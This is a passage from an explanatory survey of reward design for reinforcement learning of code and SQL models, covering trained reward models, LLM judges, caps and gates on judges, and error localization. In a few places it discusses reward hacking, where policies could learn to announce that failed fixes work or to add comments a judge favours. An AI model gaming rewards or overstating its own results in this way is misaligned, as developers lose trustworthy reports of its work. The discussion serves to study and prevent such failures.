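The simplest checks can also make a model worse. Training DiffuCoder on the syntax reward lowered its HumanEval score from 65.2% to 49.4%. A program that does nothing can still earn this reward. Training on the sum of the format and execution rewards also gave a low score, 47.6%. Introducing format, syntax, static checking and execution rewards in stages gave 64.6%, still slightly below the starting score.

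None of the five rewards came from an LLM judge. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) includes a small comparison between training on tests and training on a teacher model's critiques. The policy, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, solved 78.6% of HumanEval before training, 79.0% after training on tests, and 76.3% after training on critiques. On MBPP, the scores were 65.4%, 67.4% and 66.1%. The differences are small, and the paper gives few details about how the teacher graded programs, but training on tests scored higher on both benchmarks.

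### Reward models trained on test results

One attempt to repair real software can involve dozens of commands in a large repository. A developer can train a reward model to read the record of an attempt and predict whether the tests would pass. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) built one from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time.

They first had Qwen3-Coder and Claude models attempt thousands of repair tasks. Software ran each task's tests on the result and labeled the attempt as resolved or unresolved. The reward model then learned to read the whole attempt and answer YES or NO. Its score is the probability of YES as a share of the two:

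```
s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))
```

Researchers call such a model execution-free because it scores an attempt without running anything. Its training labels still come from execution, so it can learn the tests' mistakes. Some of the training tasks came from SWE-Gym, whose tests often reject reasonable fixes. If a test requires one exact warning message, the reward model learns from the label that other wordings are wrong.

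The record of an attempt also contains execution results, because the agent runs commands as it works. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained a similar scorer and used it to pick one of 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks. The chosen attempt was correct for 42.8% of tasks when the scorer was given the whole record, and for 37.6% when it was given only the final patch.

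Jain and colleagues argue that the scorer relies too much on what the agent says about its own work. In one failed attempt, the passages to which the scorer gave the most attention included the agent's announcement that the fix worked. But some of the benefit of the full record could come from real test output, which is legitimate evidence. The distinction matters more in training than in picking among finished attempts, because if confident announcements raise the score, a policy can learn to make them whether or not the fix works.

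A more basic problem is that the record of an attempt can be too long for the reward model to read. In Shum and colleagues' experiment, a reward model limited to 32,000 tokens, as in much earlier work, could score only 12.5% of the attempts. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, it could score 99.5%. The model also needed enough training data. With fewer than 5,000 training examples, having more attempts to choose from sometimes made the final choice worse, because a single wrong attempt with a mistakenly high score can be chosen over a correct one.

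### Why picking the best attempt is not enough

Developers often evaluate a reward model by how well it picks the best of many attempts. Shum and colleagues found that this can be a poor guide to how well the model works in training. Two of their early reward models improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, one led to steady improvement, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

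A small constructed example shows how this can happen. Four attempts receive these scores:

| Attempt | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | +1.25 |
| Correct | 0.20 | −1.53 |
| Wrong | 0.70 | +0.32 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | −0.05 |

The highest-scoring of the four attempts is correct, so the reward model looks perfect when it only has to pick the best attempt. Training uses all four scores, however, and it penalizes the second correct attempt most and makes one wrong attempt more likely.

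AUC, the chance that a correct attempt outscores a wrong one, depends on all four. It is 0.5 in this example, no better than guessing. The AUCs of Shum and colleagues' two reward models differed by 0.095. The finished SWE-RM has an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 on attempts by two Qwen3-Coder models, so it ranks a wrong attempt above a correct one more than a fifth of the time.

They also measured calibration, which is how well a score matches the true chance of success. If a well-calibrated reward model gives 100 attempts a score of about 0.9, about 90 should be correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap, across ranges of scores, between the average score and the share of attempts that were correct. The reward model that led to a collapse had about three times the error of the other.

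Calibration probably matters less on its own than this comparison suggests. A reward model that gives every correct attempt 0.9 and every wrong one 0.6 is badly calibrated, but GRPO's scaling produces the same advantages as it would from scores of 1 and 0. Calibration starts to matter when developers add the score to another reward, because the size of the score then determines how much it counts. The reward model that caused the collapse was worse at both ranking and calibration, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but poor ranking is enough to explain the collapse.

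### Combining a trained score with tests

SWE-RM's score, s, can supplement test results instead of replacing them. Shum and colleagues used this reward:

```
tests pass                  reward = 1 + s
finished, but tests fail    reward = s
unfinished                  reward = s − 0.5
```

Since s lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt can't outscore one that passes. The score ranks attempts with the same test result, so a group in which every attempt fails still provides a training signal. The score would add nothing if it were the same for every attempt, as Han and colleagues proved for judges.

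With this combined reward, a Qwen3 policy solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when it trained on tests alone. The gap is 15 tasks. Results on four other benchmarks point the same way:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
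| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Weaker reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests on these benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it improved the policy faster at first but less later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in its scores. The weaker reward model in the last row picked the best attempt about as well as SWE-RM, but the policy trained with it scored far below the others. In *Graph-Reward-SQL*, a trained reward model clearly did worse than execution, but that model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

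Jain and colleagues chose among finished attempts by combining their trained scorer's ratings with results from new tests that a model wrote for each task. The method keeps only the attempts with the highest scores, then adds the number of new tests each one passes to the scorer's probability of success. Because that probability is at most 1, it mainly breaks ties between attempts that pass the same number of new tests. The method also filters out attempts that break existing tests.

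With 26 attempts per task, the tests chose a correct one for 43.7% of tasks and the scorer for 42.8%. Together they reached 51.0%, while 64.4% of tasks had at least one correct attempt. The two kinds of evidence seem to fail on different tasks. For most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests could distinguish the best correct patches from the best wrong ones, so many attempts tied. On a few tasks, up to a tenth of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. Keeping only highly rated attempts limited the harm from such tests, and without this step the result fell to 49.8%. The experiment didn't use the combined score as a reward, so it doesn't show whether a policy could learn to exploit it.

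### Capping a judge's influence

SWE-RM learned from test results. A general-purpose judge has no such training, which gives developers more reason to limit its influence. Kolekar, Sisman and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, did this for an Amazon system that writes code to answer questions about advertising data. Its reward has four parts:

```
reward = outcome + α·process + λ·consistency + γ·judge
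```

The outcome score comes from execution and tests. The process score covers tool use and code quality, and the consistency score covers whether the code follows the stated plan and whether repeated runs agree. The judge grades how well the answer fits the business request. An attempt that fails execution can't earn a favorable total from the judge's score alone, which keeps a policy from replacing working code with a persuasive explanation.

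A cap on the total only partly limits the judge's influence in GRPO, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts. If the judge adds 0.02 to the reward of one of eight otherwise equal failures, that attempt gets the same advantage as if the judge had added a full point. The cap prevents failed attempts from scoring higher than successful ones, but when every attempt fails, the judge's scores still determine which failure training reinforces. SWE-RM's combined reward has the same property.

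Reinforcement learning with the full reward raised *CRAFT*'s overall score from 2.6 to 9.6 points above that of a baseline with the whole schema in its prompt. Kolekar and colleagues don't report the weights or a run without the judge, so the judge's share of the gain is unknown.

They also used judges to select the examples for the training stage before reinforcement learning. Of about 100,000 generated attempts, 42,100 failed to run and 20,500 returned incomplete results. A group of LLM judges then rejected 22,300 of the remaining 37,400 because they judged that the request, plan and code didn't match. If those verdicts were right, most of the code that ran and returned complete results still had a mismatch, but the paper doesn't report how often the judges were wrong.

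### Consulting the judge only after a check passes

A stricter rule is to ignore the judge unless an attempt passes an automatic check. Tong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, trained a customer-service agent this way. The agent calls tools, for example to look up a booking, and writes replies to the user. Its reward is

```
reward = format + tool + answer
```

The tool part is 1 only if the tool's name, argument names and argument values all exactly match a reference call. A separate judge grades the reply as 0, 0.5 or 1, and this grade becomes the answer part if the tool part is 1. Otherwise the answer part is 0. Nothing runs during this check, so it is closer to comparing a SQL query with reference text than to executing the query.

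The rule stops a policy from earning reward for a fluent reply without a correct tool call to support it. Unlike a cap, it also removes the judge's influence from groups in which no attempt passes the check. But an exact comparison can reject a valid call that differs from the reference, and the judge can't correct that mistake.

Tong and colleagues compared three versions of the reward on τ-bench and τ²-bench, two tests of tool use in conversations with customers.

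| Reward | τ-bench | τ²-bench | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for tool calls, judge always counts | 30.9% | 29.2% | 33.2% |
| Exact tool match, judge always counts | 37.3% | 31.9% | 36.2% |
| Exact match with penalty, judge counts only after a match | 43.9% | 36.5% | 29.6% |

The last version was best at using tools but worst on the reasoning tests. It also added a penalty of −1 for wrong tool calls, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from limiting the judge.

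Even with this limit, the choice of judge mattered a lot. With the final reward and the same policy, a 235-billion-parameter judge led to a score of 43.9% on τ-bench, compared with 35.2% for a 122-billion-parameter judge and 25.7% for a 27-billion-parameter judge. These scores differ more than those for the three rewards. A check can keep a judge from rewarding unsupported replies, but a poor judge can still train the policy badly through its scores for the attempts that pass.

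*Reasoning-SQL* uses its judge to score only queries that fail execution, which helps to rank failures when successes are rare. *ARC* applies nearly the opposite rule. Its judge ranks successes and becomes more useful as the policy improves.

### Using a model to locate the error

The main method in Kumar and colleagues' paper gives the LLM an even smaller role. Tests determine which programs fail, and the LLM helps locate the errors in those programs.

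To spare the parts of a failed program that are right, Kumar and colleagues run it and a reference solution on the first test input that fails, and record the values of their variables as they go. An LLM compares the two records and marks the earliest point where they differ. Training then applies the entire advantage to the tokens at that point:

```
advantage per token = A / (number of tokens in the marked part)
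all other tokens    = 0
```

In one example, a program should find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. For the list 1, 3, 3, 5, the answer is 3, but the program returns 4 because it compares numbers with `>=` instead of `>`. The two records first differ when the program compares the two 3s, so the penalty applies to that comparison and not to the loops around it.

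The method raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to 82.1% on HumanEval and 68.9% on MBPP, and took 18% more training time than ordinary GRPO. Marking a random part of the program gave 79.6% and 67.1%, close to ordinary GRPO's 79.0% and 67.4%. This is good evidence that it matters which part is marked.

The results are less convincing when the LLM that locates errors is small. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model in that role, the policy scored 78.9% on HumanEval and 66.1% on MBPP, no better than with ordinary GRPO. Kumar and colleagues point out that the policy still beat the error-locating model's own HumanEval score of 70.7%, which they take as evidence that the policy wasn't just copying that model's knowledge. But the policy was already well ahead of that model before training, at 78.6%.

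A mistake by the LLM puts the penalty in the wrong place but can't turn a failed test into a pass. However, the method needs a correct reference solution and withholds reward from programs that break structural rules drawn from it. A correct program that takes a different approach can therefore lose its reward, though Kumar and colleagues say this appears to be rare.

### Questions that have no correct query

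Sometimes a model should not respond to a question with SQL. For example, no query on the orders table can count the orders the shop received last week, because the table has no dates. A policy that always writes SQL will still write a query for this question.

Tian, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to recognize such cases at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. When the reference response is SQL, a query whose result matches gets an accuracy score of 1. Other queries can get partial credit for similar structure and similar results. When the reference is a clarifying question or a refusal, software converts both texts to lists of numbers called embeddings and measures their similarity, ρ:

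```
ρ at least 0.96         accuracy = ρ
ρ from 0.90 to 0.96     accuracy = 0.8·ρ
ρ below 0.90            accuracy = 0
```

The training reward uses a similarity score based on embeddings. An LLM judge could replace this score, but Tian and colleagues chose embeddings because they take less computing. They use GPT-4o as a judge only in the final evaluation, where it compares the trained model's text responses with the references and the majority of three verdicts decides the result.

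The full reward is 1.5 times accuracy, plus 1 for correct formatting and 0.9 for valid output, minus a penalty for very long responses. Valid output means SQL that the database engine accepts, or text when the reference is also text. With these weights, a clarifying question that closely matches the reference scores up to 3.4. Invented but valid SQL scores 1.9, and so does a sensible clarifying question whose similarity to the reference is below 0.90. The formula therefore discourages invented SQL only when the group contains a response worded much like the reference.

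On 1,262 held-out examples, average accuracy across eight kinds of task rose from 67.6% before reinforcement learning to 91.5% after it. Correct responses to ambiguous questions rose from 68.8% to 94.5%, and correct refusals when the schema lacked a needed column rose from 42.4% to 93.3%. The same process generated the test examples and the training data, so real users' questions may be harder.

Tian and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Without the score for valid output, average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, and accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by 8.2. Without partial credit for SQL, accuracy on multi-step queries fell from 81.7% to 75.2%. They kept the execution match and the text similarity in every version, so the experiment doesn't show how much either contributed or how a judge would have compared.

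### Readability, ambiguity and business meaning

A readable program and a convoluted one get the same execution reward if both return the right answer. Pylint can detect some of the differences, such as unused variables and missing docstrings, but it can't check whether a docstring is accurate or a name is helpful. An LLM judge can at least be asked to assess both.

The evidence on how well judges answer these questions is limited and not very encouraging. In the studies described earlier, judges agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and they objected to unfashionable code. Misleading names and comments also swayed them. A judge's readability score may therefore partly reflect its stylistic preferences or what the names and comments claim about the code.

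A rule like the one in *ARC* would make such errors less harmful. If all the shop's queries return the right result, execution gives them equal rewards, and a judge could favor the one without a needless join. If the execution check is sound, a bad verdict would then favor a clumsy query but not a wrong one. The judge would still determine every advantage in that group, so a policy could learn to add whatever comments the judge rewards.

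General-purpose models seem to recognize ambiguity less reliably than missing information. On Tian and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet responded correctly to 87.5% of questions about undefined business measures but only 16.1% of ambiguous questions. GPT-5 scored 70.5% and 5.6%. These figures measure answering rather than judging, and they partly reflect one company's rules about when to ask for clarification. Still, a model that misses an ambiguity when it answers may also miss it when it grades. GPT-4o, the judge in that evaluation, responded correctly to only 2.2% of the ambiguous questions itself, although judging was easier because it could compare each response with a reference.

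Business meaning depends on facts that may not be in the code or the schema. At Li Auto, counting "net new leads" means selecting rows with a particular flag and then counting distinct customer accounts. A judge without that definition has no basis for requiring the flag. Once someone writes the definition down, they can also write a reference query, and execution can check most of the definition.

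*CRAFT* uses a judge to score business meaning, but the paper doesn't report how often the judge agrees with experts. Kolekar and colleagues put misread measures, scopes and data sources at the top of their list of problems to diagnose, and plan to have experts review attempts that earn high rewards or that judges disagree about. The shop manager's question has a similar problem. The reference query counts customers with pending orders and returns 3, but the answer would be 2 if the manager wanted only customers whose orders had shipped. Neither the database nor a judge that reads the question can determine which the manager meant.
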